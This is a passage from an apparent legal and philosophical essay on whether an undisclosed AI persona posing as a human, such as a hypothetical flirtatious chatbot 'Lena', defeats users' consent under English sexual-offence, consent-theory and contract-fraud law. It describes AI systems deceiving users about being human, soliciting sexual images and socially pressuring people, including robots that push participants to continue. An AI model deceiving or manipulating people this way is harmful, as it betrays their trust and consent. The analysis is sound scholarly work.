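Later courts have not resolved the tension. Two months after *R v B*, the Court of Appeal said in another case that it did not need to decide how the decisions fit together. *Rape and Sexual Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for its own lawyers, says in an edition from before December 2024 that section 76 applies only in rare cases. Its discussion of section 76 covers *Jheeta* and *Bingham* but not *Devonald*. In *R v BVA* (2025), the Court of Appeal summarized *Devonald* without criticizing it. The decision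 is still good law, but a prosecutor would be unwise to rely on it in a case with very different facts.

Lady Justice Hallett also remarked in *R v B* that the court need "look no further" than section 74, the general definition of consent. Her remark only weakly supports the idea that a false identity undoes consent by itself, because the invented men had also blackmailed the girlfriend. It does show that prosecutors can rely on section 74 instead of section 76. Section 74 is harder for them to use because the defendant can still argue that he reasonably believed the victim consented, which section 76 rules out.

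### McNally and Monica: which facts about a person count

The Court of Appeal's *McNally v R* (2013) also began with an invented person online. Justine McNally was 13 when she met a girl a year younger, known in the judgment as M, through the social game Habbo. McNally used a male avatar called Scott. They had a relationship by message and phone for more than three years. After M turned 16, McNally visited her in London, dressed as a boy, and they had sexual contact. M told the police she had agreed because she believed Scott was a boy. McNally pleaded guilty to six counts of assault by penetration and later appealed.

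Her barrister argued that gender is an attribute, like age, marital status or wealth, and that lies about attributes cannot undo consent. The judges agreed that a lie about wealth obviously would not undo it, but they thought gender was different. M had chosen sexual encounters with a boy, and the deception took away her freedom to decide whether she wanted one with a girl. They upheld the convictions under section 74 but replaced three years' detention with a suspended sentence of nine months.

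So an attribute can count even when the physical act is the same. The judges decided which attributes count by approaching choice "in a broad commonsense way", which gives a company or a user little help in predicting the next case. Even the attribute in *McNally* is disputed. In July 2026 the campaign group Sex Matters (2026) challenged prosecutors' guidance on such cases, arguing that a suspect's own gender identity has no bearing on whether a deception undoes consent. That argument matters a great deal to transgender defendants, but it hardly affects a company with a chatbot, because the company could not plausibly claim that its software sincerely identifies as a woman.

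In *Monica v DPP* (2018), the High Court considered a much fuller false identity. Andrew Boyling, a London police officer, infiltrated an environmental protest movement under the name Jim Sutton. In 1997 he had a six-month sexual relationship with an activist, known in the case as Monica. She learned who he was only in 2011. Prosecutors accepted that she would have refused had she known, but they declined to charge him with rape, and she asked the High Court to overturn that decision.

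Her barrister proposed that a lie should undo consent if it was both objectively serious and critical to the woman's decision. The judges could find no such test in earlier cases. They shared Wills's worry in *Clarence* about making bigamists guilty of rape, and thought that only Parliament could make so large a change. They said judges had so far extended the law only to deceptions that were closely connected to the sexual act, or so fundamental because of that connection that they amounted to impersonation. They agreed with the prosecutors that *McNally* could belong in this last group, because sexuality is so central to a person's identity, but found that a false name, job and set of political beliefs did not.

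*Monica* is therefore the most useful decision for a company that wants to argue that its persona's humanity is a background fact. But prosecutors had concluded that Boyling was genuinely attracted to Monica, and the judges thought they were entitled to reach that conclusion. Although she was badly wrong about him, he was a real man who wanted to be with her.

Some women deceived by undercover officers have won claims outside the criminal courts. Rothwell reports in the *Law Gazette* that Kate Wilson won £229,472 in compensation from the police in 2022 for breaches of her human rights. Such claims are brought against public bodies, so the user of a private company's chatbot would need another remedy.

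### Someone with a grudge runs the bot

In the earlier example, a man undressed for Lena, an AI system he took for a woman. Suppose instead that he takes sexual pictures of himself and sends them to Lena, and that an acquaintance with a grudge set Lena up at home with an ordinary language model. The acquaintance told the model to pose as a woman, steer the conversation to sex and ask for pictures, which he plans to show to the man's friends.

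This case resembles *Devonald*, except that software typed the messages. The acquaintance intended to deceive the man and obtain the pictures. His purpose was to humiliate the man, who thought the exchange was motivated by desire. A court would have little reason to treat the software as anything more than the acquaintance's tool, and section 76 would probably apply.

If the acquaintance instead wants the pictures for his own arousal, *R v B* suggests that section 76 does not apply, because someone really is looking at them for sexual pleasure. Prosecutors could still use section 74 and cite *McNally*, since the user chose to show himself to a woman and a man was looking. If the acquaintance is a woman, that argument also fails. The user would then have sent pictures to a woman who wanted to see them, although she used a false name and had a machine write her messages. After *Monica*, her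 conduct might well be lawful, even if he found it very unpleasant.

The pictures could also cause difficulty, because section 4 requires that the user engaged in a sexual activity. Posing for a new picture very likely qualifies, but forwarding one that he took last year might not.

### A company runs the bot for profit

Suppose a company runs Lena to sell subscriptions, and none of its staff read the conversations or look at the pictures. The user sees the same messages, but the prosecution has much more to explain.

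| What prosecutors would need to show | The acquaintance with a grudge | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody intentionally caused the sexual activity | He told the software to ask for pictures. | Staff built a flirtatious persona, but no employee wrote or saw this request. |
| Somebody intentionally deceived the user | He told the software to pose as a woman. | Staff may have told it to claim to be human, or the model may have produced the claim without any such instruction. |
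| The act had a purpose the user did not know about | He wanted to humiliate the user. | The company wanted revenue, and nobody looked at the pictures. |
| There was no reasonable belief in consent | Section 76 would settle this against him. | Unless section 76 applies, the company can say it thought users knew. |

The software has no purpose that a court could weigh, so the court would have to consider the company's purpose. Prosecutors could argue that the user thought he was pleasing a woman when he was helping to sell subscriptions. *R v B* is easier to distinguish here than in the acquaintance's case, because the girlfriend in *R v B* had a real viewer who felt the desire she imagined, and Lena's user had no such viewer.

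The company would answer that money was a mere motive, as in *Linekar*. That answer is weakened because the money in *Linekar* was the victim's reason for agreeing, whereas here it is the deceiver's reason for asking. A better answer is that the user's own purpose was sexual enjoyment, which he got. The stored conversation would be important evidence of his purpose. In *Devonald*, prosecutors used the messages to show that the boy was trying to please Cassey, and a user's repeated questions about whether Lena liked his pictures would suggest much the same about him. Even so, judges who read section 76 strictly would probably find that it does not apply here and turn to section 74.

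The trial judge's directions in *BVA* suggest what a jury would then have to decide. He told the jurors to ask whether the woman had agreed to the touching only on condition that nobody filmed it. They also had to decide whether the filming was part of the touching or merely part of its surroundings, and whether the man might reasonably have believed she consented. In Lena's case, the jurors would ask whether the user agreed only on condition that Lena was a real woman, and whether her being a real woman was part of the sexual exchange. It could count against the user if he knowingly exchanges sexual messages with other chatbots. Clough raises a similar question about *McNally*, asking whether a bisexual victim would have the same claim as M.

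*McNally* is a better guide than *Monica* on whether a real woman was part of the exchange, because nobody was there to desire Lena's user. But judges who thought accepting Monica's claim would be a leap that should be left to Parliament might say the same about his claim.

Finding a guilty person inside the company may be the hardest part. Young, in *When chatbots mislead*, writes that the law of misrepresentation traditionally depends on human intention and agency, and that autonomous AI systems strain both. She is writing about legal responsibility for false or misleading information, but the strain is greater in a criminal trial, where prosecutors must prove intention beyond reasonable doubt. A manager who wrote "never admit to being an AI" into Lena's instructions is an obvious deceiver, but if the manager wrote only "be warm and stay in character", perhaps nobody at the company chose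 the false answer.

A recent UK statute makes the manager's role more important. According to the law firm Wiggin, it extends companies' criminal liability for offenses by their senior managers. Prosecutors must still show that a senior manager committed an offense. The statute also makes it a crime to create or supply an AI chatbot that produces certain prohibited content, but that offense doesn't address a chatbot posing as a woman.

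### No reported prosecution

No English prosecution for sexual deception by an AI persona appears to have been reported by December 2026, and no legal commentary from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply *Devonald* to such a persona. Lawyers have instead written about related problems, such as blackmail with deepfake images and chatbots that give customers false information.

The Criminal Law Reform Now Network, a group of academics and practicing lawyers, drafted an offense in 2023 that would make such a prosecution easier: inducing a person to engage in sexual activity by deception. The draft would fill the gap Parliament left when it repealed the old false-pretenses offense, and it leaves consent out altogether. As Rothwell describes it, the lie could be about anything the liar knew or believed was a dealbreaker for the other person, provided the liar had no reasonable excuse.

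Critics worry that this would put lying spouses on trial. The Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, has not yet proposed any reforms. Its *Consent in the criminal law* calls the present law "unsettled, incoherent, and unpredictable" and promises a thorough review.

The draft offense fits Lena's case better than the present law, because nobody would have to decide whether being human is part of a sexual act. A man who asks whether he is talking to a real woman before he sends a picture has shown that the answer matters to him. Prosecutors would still have to prove that somebody at the company knew or believed it mattered, which would be difficult if his question had gone only to the software.

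## The argument that hiding an AI undermines a user's choice

In *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, Marchegiani (2024) argues that people who mistake an AI system for a human are not fully making their own choices. She defines autonomy as the ability to act according to one's values, and says that hiding an AI reduces it. Since nobody can know everything about what they are doing, she needs a way to identify which mistakes reduce autonomy.

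### Two tests for a mistake that matters

Under Marchegiani's intention test, a mistake about a fact reduces someone's autonomy if she had to be right about that fact for her choice to match her intention. If a woman who wants to go to Oxford boards a train to Cambridge by mistake, her choice doesn't match her intention. If she boards the Oxford train but wrongly thinks it continues to Manchester, she still gets where she meant to go, so the mistake doesn't reduce her autonomy.

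The materiality test comes from *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK Supreme Court decision about what doctors must tell patients. On this test, a mistake reduces autonomy if a reasonable person in the same position would take the truth into account. The judges also counted a fact as material if the doctor should know that this particular patient would care about it. Marchegiani drops that second part as irrelevant to her argument, but it would cover a user who says she wants to talk only to a human.

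She compares hidden AI to the "hi mum" scam, in which a stranger texts a parent, poses as their son or daughter who has lost a phone, and asks for cab money. The parent thinks they are helping their child but is paying a criminal. No reasonable parent who knew the truth would pay, so the mistake meets both tests.

Marchegiani's other example is Smith, who reports a spam post through a social media site's help chat without realizing that an AI is answering. Smith is patient and polite, and she answers questions about how she uses the site. According to Marchegiani, Smith is polite because she doesn't want to hurt anyone's feelings, but software has no feelings. Smith also shares information to build a connection, and Marchegiani adds that people expect a human to forget some details and use some judgment about the rest.

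The comparison with the scam is weaker than it looks because the parent's money goes to someone the parent never meant to pay, whereas Smith's information goes to the company she meant to give it to. A closer parallel would be a parent who sends cab money to their real daughter after a friend types the message for her. Many people also thank chatbots they know are software, out of habit or because they dislike being rude, so courtesy need not depend on the listener having feelings.

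Marchegiani's point about memory is better. If Smith mentioned something private because she thought a clerk would soon forget it, she was wrong about what would happen to her information. But companies also keep transcripts of chats with human clerks, so she might have been just as wrong if the clerk had been human.

### From a weaker choice to no permission

Marchegiani concludes that the user's autonomy is diminished, and she worries about the cumulative effect of many such conversations. She does not conclude that the user's consent is void. To get there, her argument would need an extra step, the fourth one here:

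1. The user believes she is talking to a human, and she is wrong.
2. Her mistake meets the intention test or the materiality test.
3. Her choice is therefore less autonomous than it would have been.
4. Permission has no effect if it comes from a choice that is less autonomous in this way.
5. The user's permission therefore has no effect.

As it stands, the fourth step is false. The woman on the wrong train made a less autonomous choice, but the railway did not abduct her by taking her to Cambridge. Because autonomy comes in degrees and permission for a particular act is either valid or not, anyone defending the fourth step has to say how much autonomy a person can lose before her permission is no longer valid.

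In *Montgomery*, Nadine Montgomery's doctor did not warn her that, because she had diabetes, her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth. Her son was born with severe injuries. She sued for negligence and won because the doctor had failed in a duty to inform her. The judges did not hold that the doctor had treated her without consent. English law generally accepts a patient's consent as real if she understands in broad terms what the doctor will do. A doctor can therefore wrong a patient by withholding a material fact even though she consented, and a company that hides an AI could wrong a user in the same way.

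### What the user meant to allow

The best replacement for the fourth step is Dougherty's principle that deception about a dealbreaker invalidates consent. He defends it for sex, but one of his arguments rests on a general account of consent, the Intentions Thesis, which holds that people give up only the rights they intend to give up. Their intentions can exclude things they have never considered. Someone who sets out to buy a puppy does not intend to buy a rabid one, even if she has never thought about rabies.

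Dougherty illustrates the idea with an example. His friend Aisha wants to bring her Chihuahua into his apartment. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him it is a Great Dane, and he gives her the key. Dougherty argues that he agreed to let in a Great Dane and that Aisha has in effect trespassed, even though she might say he agreed to let in her dog. He thinks the same is true even if he never said "no Chihuahuas" aloud, and even if Aisha was unsure whether he would object and lied in case he did.

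On Dougherty's account, the man who undressed for the AI persona Lena gave permission only for a woman to watch him, even if he never thought to say so. This is a better argument than one based on autonomy alone, because it explains why he had not permitted what the company did.

Dougherty also argues against ranking lies by how much their subject matters. He thinks disagreements about whether a lover's religion or politics is central to sex reveal a habit of judging some reasons for refusing as better than others. In *Deception and Consent*, he describes Ana Margarita Martinez, who married a man in Florida believing he was a fellow Cuban dissident. The man was a spy for the Cuban government, and she sued that government for non-consensual sex. Dougherty thinks each person decides which facts about a partner matter. On this view, a company could not answer Lena's user by calling his preference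 for humans a prejudice.

In the hardest case for this account, Courtney lets Candace store a pair of antique skis in her basement. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney has not validly consented. He says Candace seems innocent only because her ignorance excuses her. If Candace had known, nobody would say she had permission, and Courtney's consent cannot depend on what Candace knows.

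Millum and Bromwich would reject that last step, since they think the conduct of the person asking affects whether consent is valid. The disagreement matters when a company stays silent about its AI. Dougherty thinks the silent company lacks the user's permission, just as a company that lies does, and that the two differ only in how much blame they deserve. He would blame the silent company if it foresaw the user's mistake or took an excessive risk of causing it. He allows that someone with an unusual requirement, such as sleeping only with people born under Pisces, may have to mention it. Wanting a human partner in a sexual conversation is not unusual, so the company should expect it.

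Dougherty is less strict about property. He thinks the law might let Candace keep the skis in the basement until the lease ends, because people need to rely on their arrangements, but he would not accept the same compromise about anyone's body. So even on his strict view, the law could let an internet company keep the $60 it charged for a router through a hidden AI, while still treating Lena's user as having given no permission for anything sexual.

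### Lying about Yale

An obvious objection is that this principle lets even a trivial lie invalidate consent. Tilton and Ichikawa describe four sexual deceptions, ranging from a lie about identity to one about taste, and stipulate that each victim would have refused had they known the truth. Many people would call the worst deception assault and the mildest merely shabby, but Dougherty has to say that none of the victims consented.

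Rubenfeld (2013), in *The Riddle of Rape-by-Deception and the Myth of Sexual Autonomy*, begins from the same problem but accepts that deception defeats consent. Someone who gets into a house by posing as a meter reader is trespassing, and someone who runs a Ponzi scheme is stealing. He argues that if rape were simply sex without consent, a man who got sex by lying about attending Yale would be a rapist. Rubenfeld thinks this is absurd and concludes that rape must also involve force or the threat of it. He describes rape as a violation of "self-possession", a right that slavery and torture also violate.

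Dougherty replied that, if certain practical worries could be settled, we should reluctantly accept that the man who lied about Yale could be guilty of rape. Rubenfeld (2013), in *Rape-by-Deception*, admits that he has no conclusive argument against this view. He points out that, on this view, a seventeen-year-old girl who got a man to have sex with her by saying she was eighteen would also be a rapist.

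The judges in *Lawrance* avoided such results by not treating the but-for test as sufficient. Someone who agrees with Rubenfeld can say that Lena's user did not validly consent and still deny that anyone committed a grave sexual crime.

Rubenfeld makes the rest of the law sound more consistent than it is. He cites many judges who said that consent obtained by fraud is "no consent at all". That description fits someone who enters a home by posing as a meter reader better than it fits most sales, because a contract obtained by fraud usually stands until the victim cancels it.

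Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, rejects the idea that every consequential sexual lie is seriously wrong. He argues that deception need not seriously undermine consent, and that a serious deception may be wrong partly for other reasons. On this view, a user humiliated by a company's lie could have a serious complaint even if he had consented.

### Weak objections and particular people

Manson (2017), in *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex*, offers a way to discount trivial lies without ranking the topics people lie about, by distinguishing weak dealbreakers from strong ones. Suppose a woman does not want to sleep with older men, and a man dyes his hair to look younger. She would have refused had she known his age, but her dealbreaker is weak, because she liked him and might easily have changed her mind about older men instead. A devout woman who would rather die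 than sleep with someone outside her religion has a strong dealbreaker. A lie about religion controls her decision far more than the hair dye controlled the first woman's.

Manson defends the view that only strong dealbreakers invalidate consent, just as only some kinds of pressure amount to coercion. He admits that it is hard to say how strong a dealbreaker must be, and that he has not proved the theory. It fits the cases of hidden AI fairly well. A customer who would rather deal with a human, but mostly wants her router fixed, has a weak objection to a chatbot. A man who repeatedly asks Lena whether she is real before undressing probably has a strong one. But a company dealing with thousands of people cannot know how strongly each one would object unless it asks.

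Manson's other argument depends on whether a person permits a particular individual or anyone of a certain kind. A patient who agrees to surgery permits any suitable surgeon to operate, so an unqualified person who operates does so without permission. But suppose a woman leaves a parcel of winter clothes in the street labeled for Bob, whom she takes to be homeless. Bob is a well-paid logic professor who dresses badly. Manson thinks Bob may take the clothes because she gave them to him, although she did so on a false assumption. He thinks sexual consent usually works this way too. A woman who sleeps with a man because she believes he went to Harvard gives permission to him in particular, rather than to any Harvard graduate.

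By this reasoning, the man gave Lena his permission and was only wrong to assume she was human. But Lena, unlike Bob, was not a real person, so the man's permission is more like a parcel addressed to someone who doesn't exist, which the mail carrier isn't entitled to keep.

The router customer is more like the surgical patient, because she would accept help from whoever the company puts on the support desk, and most customers would probably accept it from software too.

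### People who know it is a machine

In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) doubt that correcting the user's false belief is enough to solve the problem, at least for social robots, which use human-like speech or behavior to deal with people. They describe a study in which participants doing a dull task for a robot could quit at any time. When they tried to stop, the robot pressed them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Another robot, which adapted its script to people's cultural backgrounds, got them to help it for nearly 30% longer. A third got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them its own "secrets".

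These results suggest that information alone may not protect people from a machine's social influence. Disclosure is still useful, since someone who knows she is dealing with a machine can at least decide not to confide in it. The results are also weaker evidence about chat windows, because Berzuk and colleagues stress that people react more strongly to a robot in the room than to a character on a screen. And if a friendly manner were enough to undermine consent, many purchases from human salespeople would lack valid consent too.

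Berzuk and colleagues also discuss mistaken identity in contract law. A contract made in writing can be void if one party lied about who they were, but when people meet in person, courts presume that they know whom they are dealing with. Although a chat is in writing, the rule for written contracts is unlikely to help the deceived customer in the router case, because her contract is with the internet company and she knows which company that is.

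In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three ways a robot can deceive. It can mislead someone about the outside world, appear to have an inner state it lacks, or conceal an ability it has. He is least troubled by robots that appear to have feelings, because he thinks consistent behavior is the only evidence anyone has of feelings, even in other humans. He thinks concealed abilities are more serious and can amount to betrayal. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of a robot that closes its eyes while still watching through a camera elsewhere on its body.

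If Danaher is right, the AI's undisclosed ability to store and analyze what Smith tells it in the help chat is a bigger problem than its fake friendliness. This is persuasive for a help chat but less so for Lena's user, who wanted a woman to desire him and would not be satisfied to learn that the software had consistently behaved as if it desired him.

### Why lower sales do not show that consent was absent

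Marchegiani's best evidence that users care comes from a marketing experiment. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from human workers or voice chatbots, and varied whether and when the chatbots disclosed what they were. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as experienced workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced purchases by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. People also tend to value sympathetic messages less once they know that an AI wrote them.

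Random assignment makes this strong evidence that disclosure changed what customers did. Suppose 100 calls from undisclosed chatbots produced 20 sales. With disclosure at the start, the same number of calls would produce about four, so about 16 of the 20 buyers probably would not have bought if they had known. Those 16 meet the but-for test, though nobody can tell which buyers they are.

But many things affect sales without affecting consent. A shop may sell more when it plays slow music or prices a shirt at $19.99, and its customers' purchases are still valid. The fall in sales also doesn't show what the customers thought they were agreeing to. If a buyer understood the product and its price, he knew what he was buying, whether a human or an AI called him. To establish that his consent was void, one would need to show that buying from a human was part of what he agreed to, or accept Dougherty's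 principle that deception about any dealbreaker voids consent.

Customers thought the disclosed chatbot was less knowledgeable, although undisclosed chatbots had sold as well as experienced staff. Disclosure may therefore have corrected the false belief that the seller was human while encouraging a false belief that it knew less. A customer who hangs up on hearing the word "chatbot" has also not considered the offer. Both points make it harder to infer from the sales figures that customers objected to the purchase itself. Neither excuses hiding the AI, since people are entitled to refuse to deal with a machine for poor reasons or none.

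The experiment is more useful as evidence of what companies know. A company that has seen its own sales fall by 80% after disclosure cannot plausibly say it did not know that customers cared. On Millum and Bromwich's account, that knowledge could invalidate the consent, and on Dougherty's it would make the company culpable. Luo and colleagues also found a smaller effect among customers with more experience of AI, so a company would need its own recent figures rather than a result from 2019.

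### What people call consent

Most people don't share Dougherty's view of deception. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) gave American participants short stories in which someone lies about a known dealbreaker and the victim agrees because of the lie. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank lies to her about being married. Participants rated whether the victim consented on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

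| What the lie was about | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sexual partner was married | 100 | 77 |
| Whether insurance would cover ankle surgery | 97 | 67 |
| What police were searching for | 58 | 82 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Whether a house had termites | 48 | 73 |
| Whether a sexual partner had HIV, when he passed it on | 52 | 49 |

Only four of the 100 participants who read about Ellen rated her consent at zero. The participants still rated the wrongness of Frank's behavior at 85 out of 100. Sommers repeated the first five stories with a nationally representative sample of 252 people and found the same pattern.

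One objection is that participants may have meant only that the victim said yes. Sommers tested this by giving 111 people a story about either a lie or blackmail. In both stories, Ann goes along with having sex with Kevin. Participants rated her consent at 76 on average when he had lied about being married, but at 31 when he had threatened to reveal an embarrassing secret. An earlier group had judged the lie at least as wrong as the threat. In another study, participants thought a man deserved less punishment if he had tricked his girlfriend into agreeing to sex than if he had ignored her refusal, so they gave moral weight to the deceived woman's agreement.

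Sommers's findings are a problem for Dougherty, who expected people to find his conclusion counterintuitive and blamed moralistic attitudes to sex. Her participants said much the same about cases involving surgery, police searches and termites, which sexual moralism can hardly explain. Dougherty can still reply that the participants are wrong. Sommers herself says surveys show what people think, which is not necessarily what is right or what the law should be.

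A follow-up by Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (2022), bears directly on Marchegiani's argument. Participants were less likely to accept someone's consent as valid if the person lacked the capacity to decide autonomously, but not if the person had that capacity and failed to use it. Ordinary people therefore seem not to regard consent as missing just because a choice was less autonomous.

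The studies are limited because most of the groups were small and none of the stories in the table involves software. The stories explicitly describe the victim as agreeing, which may make participants more likely to see consent. Sommers's explanation also allows for a different result with hidden AI. She found that people do think a lie defeats consent when it concerns the essence of an activity rather than something tangential. By that standard, they would probably accept the router customer's consent. They might not accept the consent of Lena's user, because many people would say that the presence of another person is essential to what he agreed to.

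### Whether users should have known

Some of Sommers's participants blamed the victims for not checking. One wrote that the deceived woman should have been careful to "sniff things out". Users of a hidden AI can reasonably reject this blame if they could not have detected the AI. Marchegiani argues that mistaking it for a human is reasonable because, until recently, only humans could hold a sophisticated conversation, and nobody can be expected to interrogate every stranger online.

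In Turing tests, people chat with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is human. Marchegiani cites a 2023 online game, *Human or Not?*, in which players recognized an AI only 60% of the time, when random guessing would have given 50%. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a harder version, in which participants chatted with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the human. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human-like persona, participants picked it 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. They picked ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, 23% of the time.

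These participants knew that an AI might be present and were trying to detect it. Someone chatting on a dating site usually neither suspects an AI nor tries to detect one, so the results probably understate how easily an AI can fool ordinary users. Models have also improved greatly since GPT-4.5.

Marchegiani's other reason has become less convincing. By 2026, internet users have had the chance to learn that software can hold a conversation, and a customer who opens a support window has good reason to suspect that software will answer. She would be unwise to assume that "Daniel" is human. But a person on a dating site still has good reason to expect humans, because the site is for meeting them.

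Jones and Bergen's results also show how much the deployer's instructions affect whether people take an AI for a human. Without the persona, participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time. A company that writes a convincing human persona for its AI therefore has a weak case that users should have known it wasn't human.

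## OnlyFans chatters: paying for a conversation with someone else

The woman with the dead router got the replacement she wanted from the company, but other people pay for the conversation itself. On OnlyFans, fans pay "creators" for pictures, videos and private messages, many of them sexual. Some fans have sued in the United States because they believe that hired strangers, known as chatters, wrote the messages they paid for. Chatters are human, but the fans' complaint is close to the one a subscriber to the AI persona Lena would make. Anyone seeking a refund would start with contract law.

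### Borrowed names and invented ones

Fraud normally makes a contract voidable, but when the lie is about someone's identity, English courts have sometimes held that there was never a contract. The difference usually matters because the fraudster has already passed the goods to an honest third party.

In *Phillips v Brooks* (1919), a man chose a ring in a jeweler's shop and wrote a check. He said he was Sir George Bullough, a rich man the jeweler had heard of, and gave an address that the jeweler found in a directory. The jeweler let him take the ring. The check was worthless, and the man pawned the ring. The judge held that the jeweler had meant to sell to the customer in front of him, even though he was wrong about who that was. The contract was only voidable, and the jeweler had not cancelled it before the pawnbroker lent money on the ring, so the pawnbroker could keep the ring.

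*Cundy v Lindsay* (1878) had the opposite result. A fraudster called Blenkarn ordered linen handkerchiefs by post, signing his letters so that they seemed to come from Blenkiron, a respectable firm in the same street. Lindsay, the manufacturer, sent 250 dozen, and Blenkarn sold them to Cundy. The judges held that Lindsay had meant to deal only with Blenkiron, so there was no contract and Blenkarn never owned the handkerchiefs. Cundy had bought them honestly but still had to pay Lindsay for them.

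The modern authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003). According to the earlier judgment on BAILII, a man walked into a Leicester car showroom in June 1996, said his name was Patel and asked to buy a Mitsubishi Shogun. He had the real Mr Patel's stolen driving license. A finance company checked Mr Patel's credit and approved an agreement to pay for the car in installments. The man signed as Patel, took the car and sold it to Norman Hudson, who knew nothing about the fraud. A 1964 statute protects private buyers like Hudson, but only if they buy from the "debtor" named in such an agreement. The judges held by three votes to two that the man was not the debtor, because the agreement named the real Mr Patel, who had agreed to nothing. Hudson therefore had no right to the car.

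This result can be defended on commercial grounds. The Law Gazette's *Fraudulent deals on wheels*, written after the Court of Appeal had also ruled against Hudson, says the credit industry would have been astonished to learn that a customer's true identity was not critical. But Lord Nicholls, who dissented, found the distinction between identity and other attributes unconvincing. A crook who lies about his wealth and one who uses a rich man's name are both pretending that they can pay, so it is hard to see why an innocent buyer should lose the car only in the second case.

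Nicholls also criticized the maxim that fraud vitiates consent, agreeing with an earlier scholar that it is "thoroughly misleading". He wrote that whether someone consented is a fact, and that fraud can remove only the legal rights that would otherwise follow, not the fact itself. He imagined a buyer who wants only the shirt that Bobby Moore wore in the 1966 World Cup final. The seller knows this and sells him a different one. The buyer has still agreed to buy the shirt in front of him, though he can cancel the sale when he learns the truth.

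This is almost the opposite of Dougherty's view that a man who agrees to let a Great Dane into his apartment has not agreed to let in a Chihuahua. Nicholls accepted that, in a broad sense, the buyer intended to buy only Moore's shirt. But he thought contract law uses a narrower sense of intention, which depends on what the buyer believed he was looking at. That narrower sense is easier to defend for shirts, which a cheated buyer can return, than for access to someone's body.

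*King's Norton Metal v Edridge, Merrett* (1897), which Nicholls discussed, is especially relevant to AI personas. A crook ordered brass rivet wire on the letterhead of a firm with a large factory and several depots. Unlike Blenkiron, the firm did not exist. Because there was no real firm to confuse the crook with, the manufacturer had dealt with whoever wrote the letters. The contract was voidable, and the manufacturer could not recover the wire from the honest company that had bought it. By the same reasoning, a customer who signs up with an invented person has a contract with whoever invented her.

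### What a subscriber could get back

American law draws a similar line. Under Section 163 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary that American judges often follow, a victim's apparent agreement has no effect if it was induced by a false statement about the contract's character or essential terms and he had no reasonable chance to discover what he was agreeing to. Gaston, who signed the contract that Alphonse had secretly substituted, is an example. Under Section 164, a fraudulent or material false statement makes a contract voidable if the victim was justified in relying on it.

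Open Casebook's *Defenses*, a free textbook chapter, reprints the Restatement's explanation of why it matters whether a contract is void or voidable. A victim can ratify a voidable contract, making it permanently binding by accepting it, but cannot ratify a void one. American law treats honest buyers of the goods the same way the English cases do.

Suppose a man pays $20 a month for private messages from a woman and discovers after six months that software wrote them. If the contract is voidable, he can cancel it and ask for his $120 back. But if he had instead found out in March and kept chatting and paying until June, a court may find that he ratified the contract. The company cannot make that argument if the contract is void. Either way, it may argue that he enjoyed six months of conversation, which he cannot return. For a refund, the difference between void and voidable matters mainly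 if he was slow to complain after finding out.

The rule about third parties matters even less, because people don't resell conversations as they do goods. An exception might be a company that licenses its users' old chats to an AI developer. If courts applied the rule about goods to such a license, a developer that bought the license in good faith could keep using the chats if the users' agreements were voidable, but not if they were void.

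For most AI personas, the agreement will be voidable at worst. Like the router customer, Lena's subscriber knows which company he is dealing with, because its name is in the terms of service and on his card statement. The judges in *Shogun* identified the parties from the written contract, and here that contract names the deployer. The claim that Lena is human is therefore a claim about the service, as "hand-stitched" is a claim about a pair of shoes.

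A subscriber might reply that section 163 applies because a contract for a woman's company is so unlike a contract for software that the lie concerned the contract's character. The argument would be strong if the company had hidden its terms as well as its use of AI. It is weaker if the terms mentioned automated messages and he never read them, since he then had a chance to find out. The result could also be different if a criminal used an AI system to imitate a real person in writing, such as a customer's regular supplier. The customer would then be in Lindsay's position, because he meant to deal with an existing business that had no part in the deal.

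### Good paintwork and the wrong tickets

Criminal fraud depends on whether someone used a material lie to get money or property. American prosecutors usually rely on the wire fraud statute, which covers schemes carried out by phone or online and allows sentences of up to 20 years. Defendants had long argued that they were not guilty if the customer got good value.

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025). Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for a company that painted a bridge and a railroad station in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania's transportation department required its contractors to give some of the work to businesses owned by disadvantaged people. Kousisis promised to buy about $6.4 million of paint supplies from one such business, Markias. But Markias supplied nothing. It passed along other suppliers' invoices, added a small fee and made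 about $170,000. The painting was satisfactory, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

The Justices upheld his conviction unanimously, though three of them wrote separately. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, pointed out that the statute does not mention economic loss. She wrote that in older fraud law, a victim who sued for damages had to show a loss, but most courts did not require one if he only wanted to cancel the contract, or if the state was prosecuting the crime of false pretenses. In one Maine case from 1840, a man traded away a colt and five dollars for a horse that the seller falsely said was "the Charley". The court upheld the seller's conviction even though he insisted that his horse was just as good.

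Barrett relied on the materiality requirement to keep every lie from becoming a crime. Government lawyers proposed replacing the usual reasonable-person test with a stricter one, under which the lie must go to the essence of the bargain. Barrett did not decide which test applies because Kousisis had not denied that his lies were material.

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that, on the majority's reasoning, a babysitter who falsely says she has no criminal record could be guilty of a federal crime even if she looks after the children well. In his view, there is no fraud unless the victim fails to get what he bargained for. Justice Sotomayor would have decided only that someone who promises one thing and delivers something materially different cannot defend himself by saying the two are worth the same. Her example was a Yankees fan tricked into buying Mets tickets at the same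 price.

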